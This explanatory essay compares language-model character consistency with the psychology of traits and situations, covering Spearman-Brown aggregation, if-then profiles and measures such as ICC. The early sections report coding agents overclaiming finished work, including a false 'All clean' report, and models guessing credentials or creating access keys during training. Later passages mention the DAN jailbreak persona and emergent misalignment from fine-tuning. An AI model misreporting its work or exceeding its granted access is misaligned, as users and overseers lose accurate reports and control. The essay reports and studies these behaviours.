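# How consistent a language model's character is across situations, and how that changes with model size

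## What it means for a language model to have a character

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The models behind chatbots and coding tools behave in recognisable ways, such as being blunt or flattering users. A model's character is the set of traits and values it shows across many situations, judged by what it says and does. A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as honesty or agreeableness, that is stronger in some people or models than in others. Psychologists argued for decades about whether human traits carry over from one situation to another. Researchers now ask the same about language models, and whether the answer depends on a model's size.

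Suppose a chatbot has been instructed to pose as a person, but when a user asks whether it is human, it declines to lie. A programmer then uses the same model as a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on its own, then reports back. One of the program's tests fails, but the model reports that everything works. These two cases leave it unclear whether the model is honest.

Real models come close to both halves of this case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Claude Fable 5 to play a named human professional, such as a fertility counsellor or an asylum lawyer, and to stay in character. When the user asked whether they were talking to a human, the model acknowledged being an AI in 99% of cases. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave the same model 100 file-review jobs. Nobody told it to lie, but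 in 39 of the jobs it claimed a complete review when it had not seen even one line of at least one file.

The nearest evidence on failed tests, as opposed to unread files, comes from another experiment by Anthropic, which gave models the record of a coding session containing clear failures and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. This rate doesn't represent everyday use, because Anthropic had picked sessions in which the original model misled its user. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, did much better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports from ordinary use. One agent had run a code checker, kept only the line giving the number of files checked, and announced "All clean", but a later check found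 a formatting error.

Smyth and colleagues say an agent overclaims when it reports something that its own record contradicts, whether the false report is a mistake or a lie. Anthropic concedes that there is no clear line between ignoring an error and missing it, but expects ignoring to become the likelier explanation as models get better at spotting errors. The evidence from chat is also weaker than it looks. In a harder version of the test, with stronger instructions to stay in character and less direct questions (such as a request to meet in person), Fable 5 disclosed that it was an AI only 59% of the time. Whether the model is honest therefore has no useful answer unless the situations are specified.

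### Where the character comes from

A language model contains a very large number of values, called parameters, which training adjusts. Model size, or scale, usually means the number of parameters. For example, Qwen 3 32B has about 32 billion and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Developers often release a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes from one line of training. Comparisons within a family are the fairest way to study size, because models from different companies also differ in many other ways. Developers mostly don't publish parameter counts for the strongest commercial models.

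In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it more accurately predicts the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has no default character. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What's the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, because text that contains one quiz question tends to contain more.

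However, predicting text well requires some grasp of who is writing it. The article's author gave 143 words by a colleague, from a piece newer than the model, to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and it identified the colleague. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. When the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story, David was torn between friendship and ambition, then wrote a lukewarm reference. To produce that, the model needs some representation of what David wants. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author and call the characters it can simulate personas, such as a doctor, a villain or a helpful assistant.

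Post-training takes a model that can write many characters and makes it mostly play one. Developers lay out the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines. A base model can already do this passably if it first sees a few sample conversations. Developers then adjust the model's parameters to improve how it plays the part. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a model on chats that people had written, hired 40 contractors to rank its answers, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. The resulting default character is called the Assistant persona, and it is usually what people are discussing when they discuss whether Claude is honest. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mainly selects and refines a persona the model could already simulate, but they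 are unsure how complete that account is and want to see how this depends on model size.

The character can still change afterwards, most easily through a prompt. A system prompt is text that a developer or a business places before the conversation. It gives instructions and often describes who the model is. ChatGPT's first system prompt described an "Assistant"; in January 2023 OpenAI rewrote it to tell the model that it was ChatGPT. A persona prompt asks the model to play somebody else. The most famous one, from December 2022, told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, short for "do anything now", and as DAN it provided material it would otherwise have refused to provide. According to Understanding AI, users created at least 13 versions over the following year as OpenAI blocked one after another.

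Prompts don't alter a model's parameters, so they affect it only while they are in its context. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training consists largely of fine-tuning, but the question of whether a character lasts concerns training done after the Assistant persona is in place. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the resources fine-tuning needs by freezing the model's large grids of parameters and training only a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin grids. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 values instead of 16.8 million.

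Fine-tuning can affect a model's character even when it is meant to teach something else. Sharan Maiya, a researcher who led an open-source project on training model characters, told Understanding AI that "every piece of fine-tuning is character training." Maiya said that even a model fine-tuned only on mathematics probably ends up with the persona of someone good at mathematics, and whatever other qualities come with that.

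### Five things called consistency

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a consistent character without making claims about a model's inner life. A researcher collects the model's responses to a set of inputs and computes a score *s* for a trait, such as the percentage of questions the model answers truthfully. The researcher then draws fresh samples and computes the score again for each, giving scores *s*ᵢ. The smaller the mean squared deviation, the average of (*s*ᵢ − *s*)², the more consistently the model shows the trait. A character is a list of such scores, one for each trait.

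Under this definition, consistency is always relative to a set of inputs, so a steady score on quiz questions does not guarantee a steady score on coding reports. A model can also have a steady score while behaving inconsistently. For example, a model that answers each yes-or-no question by tossing a coin will score close to 50% on every batch of 100 questions, with a typical deviation of only five points, and its score would vary even less on larger batches.

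Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least five different things. They differ in what changes between one observation and the next.

| What changes | What a consistent model does |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing: the same question comes again | Asked ten times whether it would own up to a billing error, it answers yes ten times. |
| The wording of the question or the order of the options | It still answers yes when "no" comes first in the list. |
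| The kind of situation | It owns up to errors in a chat and also in a report on failed coding work. |
| The length of the conversation | It corrects a user's false belief at message 200 as readily as at message 2. |
| The model's parameters, through further training | After fine-tuning on legal documents, it owns up to errors as often as before. |

The first two rows together make up repeat consistency. The third is cross-situational consistency, the subject of the old dispute about human beings.

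A model can be consistent in one way without being consistent in others. A model that always picks the first option on a list gives the same answer every time until someone reorders the list. Rewording a question can also change the answer. Anthropic tests models on things that do not exist, asking about each one directly ("Does X exist?") and in a way that assumes it exists ("How is X usually applied?"). A model that says X doesn't exist when asked directly, but accepts the premise in the second form, has accepted something it had the knowledge to reject, so only a rejection in both forms counts as honest.

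Even perfectly consistent answers would not settle much about a model's character, because either a stable attitude or a well-rehearsed phrase could produce them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes interviews in which Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings about its own circumstances. Its ratings were highly consistent across interviews, but it also often remarked that it might be answering positively only because of its training.

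The same document gives an example of a trait that varies across situations. Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, in that it more often follows a system prompt asking it to assert something it knows to be false, when it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Yet it is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. A single honesty score for this model would depend on how much weight each situation gets, and different weights could change its ranking against older models.

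Long conversations make a model's character harder to assess because each reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so one flattering answer makes a second more likely. Ward and colleagues call a trait stationary if it stays the same over an interaction and reflective if it mirrors the model's earlier behavior in that interaction. They found that truthfulness could be either, depending on the context. In an experiment described by Understanding AI, a simulated user talked with Qwen 3 32B about AI consciousness. The model pushed back at first, but by the end, when the user mentioned worried relatives, it replied, "You're touching the edges of something real." A test that stopped after the first few messages would have missed this change.

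The last row of the table covers whether a model's character survives a change to its parameters. A tester can check the other four rows on a finished model while its parameters stay fixed. A model could pass all four of those tests and still lose its good character after brief fine-tuning.

### Two expectations about size

Larger models should arguably have steadier characters. Post-training provides evidence about who the Assistant is, and a model that predicts better should infer a fuller and more coherent picture from it. It should also more readily recognize that a status report calls for the same honesty as a chat. Some inconsistency also seems to come from a lack of ability. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no, and then said that it was correct after all. Their best guess is that the model was failing to reconcile two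 conflicting ideas of the Assistant. If they are right, such lapses should become rarer as models improve.

But the same premises also support the opposite expectation, that a larger model will leave the Assistant character more easily. A larger model may be better at playing characters in general, with the Assistant just one of many. If so, it should also portray a villain more convincingly, and it should need fewer hints to work out which character the text calls for.

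A larger model might give more uniform answers as the Assistant and also take on another character more completely when asked, much as a good actor is steady within a part and quick to change between parts. These two expectations conflict only over what happens when something pushes the model out of its default character without openly asking it to play another.

Fine-tuning can change a model's character even when the training examples don't mention character, because each example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can produce broad bad behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model with a stable character might learn the narrow habit without changing in other ways, and if models become more stable as they grow, developers can expect good character to become more durable. But larger models may instead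 become better at playing different characters, in which case they might infer a whole new character from the same examples, perhaps from fewer of them. A small amount of bad training could then most easily undo the character of the most capable models.

Training can teach a model bad behavior without anyone intending it. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that a small fraction of its practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. Some of these tasks rewarded guessing common credentials or, in extreme cases, creating new access keys. Anthropic then built new tasks without this flaw in their rewards, and every production Claude model it tested tried to guess the credentials every time. An audit concluded that around half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded such hacks or made them possible, and Anthropic temporarily removed those environments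 from future training.

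## What psychology found about traits and situations

In the 1920s, psychologists began to measure how far traits carry over between situations, and honesty was one of the first traits they studied. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. If honesty is a general trait, the children who copy answers in a classroom should also be the ones who cheat in a game. A year later, Theodore Newcomb published a similar study of extraversion. He followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp and kept daily records of behavior such as how much of the time each boy talked at meals.

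Studies like these measure cross-situational consistency with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the boys' scores in one situation perfectly predicted their scores in another, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them at all. Newcomb's correlations averaged about .14. The personality psychologist Walter Mischel (2004) writes in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that this shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to change fields. The correlations for honesty were not much higher. When Mischel reviewed several such studies in 1968, including Hartshorne and May's, he found no correlations higher than about .3 to .4 (Fleeson, 2004, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*).

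If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two boys at random, a correlation of .14 means that the boy who talks more in one situation also talks more in another about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A correlation of .30 raises this to 60 times in 100, and .40 raises it to 63.

A low correlation between people's behavior in two situations means that their standing relative to one another changes considerably. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but if everyone's talkativeness drops by the same amount, the correlation is still 1. In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, David Funder calls this relative consistency, as opposed to absolute consistency. Funder expects the most talkative person at the party to be the most talkative in the queue too. Fleeson, looking at correlations of .3 to .4, thinks that the most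 talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. On those figures, Fleeson is right about any sizeable group, because the most talkative guest is likely to talk more than any given one of the others in the seminar, but not more than all of them.

### The case against traits

In his 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel used these results to challenge the whole field. He argued that behaviour is too inconsistent for broad traits such as "honest" or "sociable" to describe individuals accurately. People remembered his estimate that the correlation between a personality measure and a behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom exceeds .30. Richard Nisbett later put the limit at .40. Psychologists who took this side, the situationists, went on to conclude that situations matter more than traits, and that people are mistaken when they see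 one another as having stable characters.

Mischel later complained that most personality psychologists had read the book as an attempt to discredit their field. He thought he had only said that researchers were looking for consistency in the wrong place.

A low correlation between a trait and behaviour does not show that situations have large effects. A correlation of .30 accounts for 9% of the variation in behaviour (.30 squared). The other 91% includes the effects of situations, but also measurement error, the effects of traits nobody measured, and differences in how people react to the same situation. To learn how much situations matter, researchers have to measure their effects directly.

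In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of some of the most famous experiments in social psychology into correlations. In one of them, students at a Princeton seminary came across a man who seemed to need help. According to W. W. Norton's *The Power of the Situation*, they usually helped if they had time and rarely did if they were in a rush. The correlation between hurry and helping was −.39. The correlation between the number of bystanders and helping was −.38. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Obedience correlated at .42 with the isolation of the victim and at .36 with how close the authority figure was.

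These are classic experiments, so they probably overstate how much situations usually affect behavior. Funder cites a later review of social psychology experiments, which found that the typical effect of a situation was .21, with about two-thirds of experiments falling between .06 and .36.

Funder also denies that a correlation of .40 is small. Suppose an employer uses a test to predict which half of a group of trainees will succeed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while a test that correlates at .40 with success would be right about 70% of the time. Some tests used in hiring have an average correlation of .41 with job performance.

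I̶t would be a mistake to read the comparison as a measurement of whether people or situations matter more in general.

The size of a situational effect depends on how large a change the experimenter makes, and the size of a trait correlation depends on how varied the people are. But the comparison does show that it is inconsistent to treat a correlation of about .4 as proof that situations are powerful and also as proof that traits are weak.

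### Averages and single occasions

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the critics had relied on single occasions, which was like measuring a trait with a one-question test. What a person does on one occasion depends on mood, health, luck and much else. Averaging over many occasions, which psychologists call aggregation, lets these influences cancel out. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, report that for several kinds of response, Epstein's scores became more reliable as he averaged over more occasions.

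The size of the gain follows from a short calculation. Treat each score as the sum of a stable part, which the person brings to every situation, and a part peculiar to the occasion. If scores in single situations correlate at r, the stable part makes up a share r of the variance (the squared spread of the scores) and the occasional part makes up 1 − r. Averaging over k situations leaves the stable part as it was but divides the variance of the occasional part by k. The correlation between two averages, each over k different situations, is therefore

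r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have known since the early twentieth century, gives the correlation between averages over many situations. If behavior in one situation correlates at .20 with behavior in another, then two averages, each over 25 situations, correlate at (25 × .20) / (1 + 24 × .20) = 5 / 5.8, or about .86.

Predicting what someone will do in one new situation is much harder, because part of the new behaviour is specific to that occasion and isn't averaged out. The correlation is then r / √(r + (1 − r)/k). With the same numbers, this is .20 / √.232, or about .42.

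| Situations averaged | Correlation with a second average of the same size | Correlation with one new situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 10 | .71 | .38 |
| 25 | .86 | .42 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

More observation does little to help predict how someone will behave in a single new situation. Even a perfect record of their past behaviour would correlate with what they do there at no more than √.20, or about .45.

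Both sides of the debate were therefore right, but about different quantities. With Newcomb's average correlation of .14, the formula implies that the boys' averages over his 21 situations would correlate at about .77 with their averages over 21 more, but at only .33 with their behaviour in any one of the new situations. The average is mostly what matters when choosing a flatmate, but a single occasion matters when deciding whether to leave a stranger alone with a full cash box.

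The formula works only if the new situations resemble the old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other. Twenty-five observations of someone in a classroom may predict their behaviour in the next lesson well but their behaviour at a party badly. Epstein had added up observations made over time, so critics could still ask whether people were consistent across different kinds of situation.

### Stable patterns of inconsistency

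Mischel and Philip Peake tested this on 63 students at Carleton College in a 1982 study. Other Carleton undergraduates first named the behaviours and settings they thought relevant to conscientiousness. The researchers then observed the 63 students repeatedly over a semester, in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. The students were fairly steady across occasions within the same kind of situation. They varied a great deal between kinds of situation, and a student could rank above most others in one and below most in another.

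The study also tested Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen's earlier proposal that a given trait describes only some people, so researchers should look for consistency among those who consider themselves consistent. At Carleton, students who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across kinds of situation than those who did not, but they were steadier over time within each kind.

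Mischel reasoned that if people behave consistently within each kind of situation but differently between kinds, the pattern of differences should itself be stable. Such a pattern is an if-then profile: if the situation is of kind A, the person does X, and if it is of kind B, the person does Y. Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies subordinates and is friendly to superiors, while the other does the opposite. Their average scores would not show this difference.

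Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for if-then profiles at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, particularly with aggression and self-control. They wanted to study situations that mattered to the children, rather than places such as the dining hall, so they first asked children and staff to describe other campers and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses." The two most prominent features were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers chose five situations that combined these features: teasing or threats from another child, a warning from an adult, a time out from an adult, a friendly approach from another child, and praise from an adult. They observed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

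In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) describe how the researchers rescaled each child's behaviour against the camp average for that situation, so that a child did not count as inconsistent merely for being more aggressive when teased, as most children are. The researchers then split each child's encounters into two sets, drew a five-point profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. If a child's variation across situations were only noise, these correlations would average zero.

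The children's profiles of behavior across situations repeated with average correlations of .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach, and this profile repeated with a correlation of .89. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly. Even across only the three unpleasant situations, the profiles repeated for verbal aggression (.48) and compliance (.45), though not reliably for whining or friendly talk.

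These correlations are modest, and each child's is calculated from only five points. Children who are at a camp because of their aggression may also have more distinctive profiles of aggression than other children. Still, the results are hard to explain if all variation around a person's average is error. Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed the Carleton data and found a profile stability of nearly .5 among students who saw themselves as consistent, and almost none among those who did not. This suggests that people who call themselves consistent may be right that their if-then profile is stable.

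Mischel's team aggregated too, although he presents if-then profiles as an alternative to aggregation. Each point on a camper's profile is an average over many encounters of one kind, which removes noise. Mischel and Epstein disagreed about what to average across. Averaging over different kinds of encounters also removes noise, but it averages out the differences between situations that make up the profile.

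### Traits as distributions of behaviour

William Fleeson studied the problem by recording how people behave in ordinary life. Participants carried small electronic devices for a few weeks. Several times a day they rated their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on each of five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. These momentary ratings are called states, and each person ends up with a distribution of them for each trait.

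A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than average behaviour varied from person to person, and it varied as much as their emotions did. Yet people's averages were stable, typically correlating at about .9 from one week to another.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how both findings can hold at once. Suppose single reports correlate at .20. The variance within each person is then four times the variance between people, so a typical person's reports spread twice as widely as people's averages do. But if everyone makes five reports a day, a weekly average covers 35 reports, and two such averages should correlate at .90.

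Fleeson slightly overstated the case for traits in concluding that the person-situation debate was over because both sides were right. A person's job, family and friends are much the same from one week to the next, so a correlation of .9 between weeks partly reflects stable circumstances. It is stronger evidence that behaviour is stable over time than that it would stay the same in a different life. The participants also rated themselves, and someone who habitually gives high ratings will do so every week.

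Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher later combined 15 studies of this type, with more than 20,000 reports of behaviour, to test how well ordinary personality questionnaires predict people's states. Questionnaire scores correlated with people's average behaviour at between .42 and .56. This is well above Mischel's ceiling but doesn't contradict it, because his ceiling applied to single behaviours. The studies again found more variation within people than between them. *How Stable, Really?*, a later review, reports that the typical person in these studies regularly showed most levels of most states.

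Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed Whole Trait Theory, which combines the two traditions. It describes a trait as a person's distribution of states, and explains those states by the kind of process Mischel studied, such as how someone interprets a situation and which goals it brings to mind. On this view, an extravert is someone who acts extraverted more often than other people but is still often quiet.

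### When situations leave no room for traits

Psychologists call a situation strong if norms, conventions or rituals narrow the differences in how people behave, and weak if there is no such standard to follow. Most people are quiet at a funeral, for example, so their behavior there reveals little about how talkative they usually are.

*Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model*, a 2013 paper, compares situations to exam questions. Hardly anyone becomes aggressive without provocation, just as hardly anyone answers a very difficult question correctly. Many people become aggressive under extreme provocation, just as many people answer a very easy question correctly. Questions at either extreme do little to distinguish between students, and by the same reasoning, traits should matter most at moderate levels of provocation.

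When a behaviour either happens or doesn't, its variance across people is p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion who do it. The variance is .25 when half of people do it and about .02 when 98% do. In the second case, very little variation is left for any trait to predict, however real the trait is.

A situation can shift behaviour a long way without being strong in this sense. John Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, reports that 65% of participants in a standard version of Milgram's experiment gave the highest shock, 450 volts. The experiment had a large effect on the average participant, but 35% stopped earlier, and the variance of .23 is close to the maximum, so there was still a lot of room for differences between people.

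### The philosophers' version

The psychological debate reached moral philosophy in the late 1990s, because a tradition going back to Aristotle bases ethics on good character. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that there may be no character traits of the kind people usually have in mind. Doris, also a philosopher, made a more limited claim. He accepts that people have stable dispositions but doubts that these are robust, meaning that they hold up when circumstances push against them. Aristotle's virtues have to be robust, since he held that good character is "firm and unchangeable" and that good people never act viciously.

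Doris thinks people instead have local traits, which are tied to particular kinds of situation. Someone may be reliably honest in one setting and reliably dishonest in another. He also rejects the assumption that good traits come together, for example that a generous person is probably also compassionate.

His opening example is an experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin in which a stranger dropped a folder of papers just as a caller left a phone booth. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime in the coin return, 14 helped, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. This amounts to a correlation of about .85, twice the size of the famous effects that Funder and Ozer calculated and four times the typical effect. An experiment with only 41 callers is a poor guide to how much trivial circumstances usually matter.

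Isen and Levin saw each caller once. Their experiment could show that a dime changed what most people did, but no experiment of this design can show whether the same people tend to be more helpful across many situations. For that, Doris has to rely on correlational studies such as Hartshorne and May's, which leave some room for general traits.

One reply from defenders of virtue is that virtue is rare, so Aristotle would have expected most people to behave badly in these experiments. Doris grants that the data can't rule out a few truly virtuous people. But he thinks the reply gives up much of what made the theory attractive, since its supporters usually claim that a good upbringing can make actual people virtuous, or nearly so.

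Another reply is that virtue consists in reliably noticing what matters morally, even if pressure sometimes prevents a person from acting on it. Doris answers that this perception also seems to depend on the situation, since some of the hurried seminarians apparently did not notice that the man needed help. He also doubts that anyone would admire a person who always perceived what mattered morally but behaved only as well as the average person.

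Mischel's work suggests a third reply, though he did not offer it as a defence of virtue. He argues that we should expect a person to behave similarly in two situations only if the situations mean the same thing to that person. A child might see letting a friend copy an answer as loyalty, and could then refuse to steal without being inconsistent. This is a fair criticism of studies that use only the researcher's definition of honesty. But it can also excuse too much, because a person who never sees their own profitable lies as lies is not honest.

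Averaging behavior over many situations gives better evidence for traits than for virtues. The averages show that some people are more honest than others overall, which is enough to answer Harman's stronger doubts. But a robust virtue also requires acting well in hard cases, and someone who ranks near the top for honesty over 25 situations can still lie in the next one.

Doris thinks it is easier to avoid a tempting situation than to rely on character once in it. He imagines someone whose spouse is away and whose colleague, after a long flirtation, invites them to dinner. A person who trusts in their own fidelity might accept, but Doris thinks they would do better to decline.

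### What the human evidence establishes

Psychologists now largely agree on how strong the correlations are. Mischel and Shoda describe the low but nonzero correlations between situations as widely accepted, and Fleeson says nobody seriously disputes the high correlations between long-run averages. People have traits in the sense that there are lasting differences in how they behave on average, but these traits only weakly predict any single act. The evidence for stable if-then profiles is good for aggression and compliance in one group of children and thinner elsewhere. It is still a matter of judgement whether to call the average or the profile someone's personality.

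Almost all of these findings are about rank order, which matters less for moral questions than it might seem. If every child in a class cheats more by the same amount when the teacher leaves the room, the correlation between the two situations is perfect. But a parent or teacher who wants to know whether the children will be honest when unsupervised needs to know how often they cheat then, which a consistency coefficient doesn't measure.

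The averages also come from situations people ordinarily meet. Milgram asked people how far they would go as participants in his experiment. They answered about 150 volts on average, nobody expected to exceed 300, and they thought at most 1 or 2% of other people would go to 450. The actual participants in the standard version reached 360 volts on average. The people predicting had a lifetime of evidence about themselves and others, but little of it came from situations like Milgram's laboratory.

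## How consistency is measured in a language model

What a model does on one occasion depends partly on its lasting tendencies, partly on the situation and partly on chance. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write this as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Y is the behaviour, such as a rating from 1 to 5. τ is the stable level, which is the same in every situation. s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise, the part that would change if the same situation were repeated.

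Some of the response to a situation is common to everyone. For example, all models write more formally for a newspaper than for Reddit. The rest is specific to the individual and is described by an if-then profile. Statisticians call this part an interaction between person and situation.

Researchers compare these parts by their variances. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

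ICC = Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(s) + Var(ε))

This is roughly the expected correlation between single observations of the same individuals in two situations, so it is the counterpart of Newcomb's .14.

The remaining variance, 1 − ICC, includes noise as well as the effect of situations. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) scored three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 people on 26 traits. They attributed 26–28% of the variance to lasting differences between people and the rest to context. When Harry and Feng reanalysed the Big Five scores with a correction for noise, the share attributed to differences between people fell to about 1%. The correction matters because people's averages over only three posts would differ noticeably even if there were no lasting differences between them.

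The 1% estimate of how stable people are is too low to be believable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it implies that averages over 35 occasions would correlate at only about .32, but the weekly averages in Fleeson's studies correlated at about .9. The estimate is probably low because the scoring was noisy. When Harry and colleagues scored the same trait in the same posts by two methods, the results correlated at .06 on average.

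Researchers need to observe the same situation repeatedly to separate noise from a real response to it. This is easier with a model than with a person, because each new conversation can start from exactly the same text, while a person can't be returned to an earlier situation. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability estimates fit together as the laws of probability require. It uses three wordings of some questions and treats the variance between wordings, σ², as noise. An average over three wordings still contains σ²/3 of noise, so subtracting σ²/3 from the mean squared deviation of these averages leaves only the deviation that persists across wordings. A model that is noisy but coherent then scores about zero. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between tries, is based on a similar separation.

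### What takes the place of the person

The "person" in these formulas can be a model, a persona or a single run. The choice changes what the result means.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) treated nine models as the persons and five text formats as the situations. Each model wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics, as news articles, Reddit posts, school essays, video scripts or in answer to a neutral request. Automatic classifiers scored the texts for 11 emotions and personality traits. On average, 40% of the variance lay between models, 40% between formats and 20% in the interaction between the two. Each score was an average over 500 texts, so these shares leave out most of the noise. They also don't show how large the differences were, and most were tiny. The median score was 0.3 percentage points from that of a reference text.

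When models take the place of people, the ICC depends on which models are in the sample. If every model were honest in every situation, their scores would not vary and the ICC would be undefined. With a little noise, the ICC would be close to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the models were inconsistent.

It is also unclear what counts as one model. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave a personality questionnaire to GPT-4o mini on its own and inside two agent frameworks, which are programs that surround a model with further instructions and steps. When the model on its own was told that it was in a place such as a restaurant or an office, its conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that runs to 60. With one of the frameworks, AutoGen, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. The model's parameters were the same in each case, so a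 trait score describes the whole system that was tested, including any framework around the model.

Harry and Feng measured the consistency of personas by having Claude Haiku 4.5 play each of the 1,667 Reddit users in the communities where that user had posted. When the model received a fixed profile, 91% of the variance lay between personas. Naming the community reduced this to 80%, and choosing an identity to suit each community reduced it to 29%. Fixed personas therefore look far more consistent than people, but part of the gap comes from how the two were measured. The model gave ratings directly, while the human scores came from noisy analysis of text.

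They also prove that a fixed persona cannot reproduce a real person's distinctive response to a situation, however detailed the persona or large the model. The proof assumes that neither the persona nor the choice of situations carries information about that response beyond the person's general type and demographics. Under that assumption, the result is close to common sense, since a model cannot supply facts about someone that it never received. It means that any if-then profile an assigned persona shows comes from the model's guess about people of that type. The experiment adds little support, because its test could not reliably detect correlations below about .04, and all three designs produced correlations smaller than that.

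If a study treats repeated runs of one model as different people, the ICC should be near zero, because the runs have no lasting differences and vary only through noise.

### Same average, same rank, same profile

A model can be consistent across situations by keeping the same average score, keeping its rank among other models, or repeating its if-then profile, which is its pattern of behavior from one situation to the next. In this invented example, researchers score three models for honesty out of 100, first in chat and then in coding reports, and later repeat the whole test.

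| Model | First round: chat, coding | Second round: chat, coding | Same average in chat and coding? | Same rank in chat and coding? | Same profile in both rounds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 99, 84 | 97, 86 | No: 98 and 85 | Yes: first in both | Yes |
| Y | 91, 49 | 89, 51 | No: 90 and 50 | No: second, then third | Yes |
| Z | 80, 60 | 60, 80 | Yes: 70 and 70 | No: third, then second | No |

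Although Model Z has the steadiest average, it is the least predictable. Model Y fails two of the tests, but anyone who knows its profile can rely on its chat answers and check its coding reports.

Each kind of consistency has its own statistic. Yu and colleagues compare a model's mean trait scores before and after introducing one of 12 situations, such as a divorce or a visit to a bar. This comparison can show that a model has become less agreeable, but not whether other models changed by the same amount.

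Trhlik and colleagues measure the consistency of rank with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every context ranks the models identically. Their average was .66, which is less impressive than it looks because five unrelated rankings would average .2. It corresponds to an average rank correlation of about .58 between two contexts. Comparing that with the correlations of .14 to .40 for people would be unfair, because those are mostly based on much less behaviour than 500 texts.

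For profiles, researchers can reuse the method from the summer camp study, with models in place of children.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats models and prompts as instruments for scoring items. Its distinction between relative and absolute reliability is similar to Funder's. Relative reliability is enough for choosing between two models, but a developer deciding whether one model is safe to release needs absolute reliability.

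### Stable within a persona, different between personas

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measure how steadily a model plays one persona and how much its answers change between personas. They told 15 models to play each of 100 personas and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times per persona, for a total of 30,000 queries per model.

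For persona p and question q, let μ(p,q) be the mean of the repeated answers and σ(p,q) their standard deviation. Averaging σ(p,q) over all personas and questions gives the typical spread of repeated answers, σ̄. Within-persona stability is its inverse:

R = 1 / σ̄

For the other measure, take one question and find the standard deviation of the personas' means around their overall mean, μ̄(q):

d(q) = √(average over personas of (μ(p,q) − μ̄(q))²)

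Persona susceptibility, S, is the average of d(q) over all questions.

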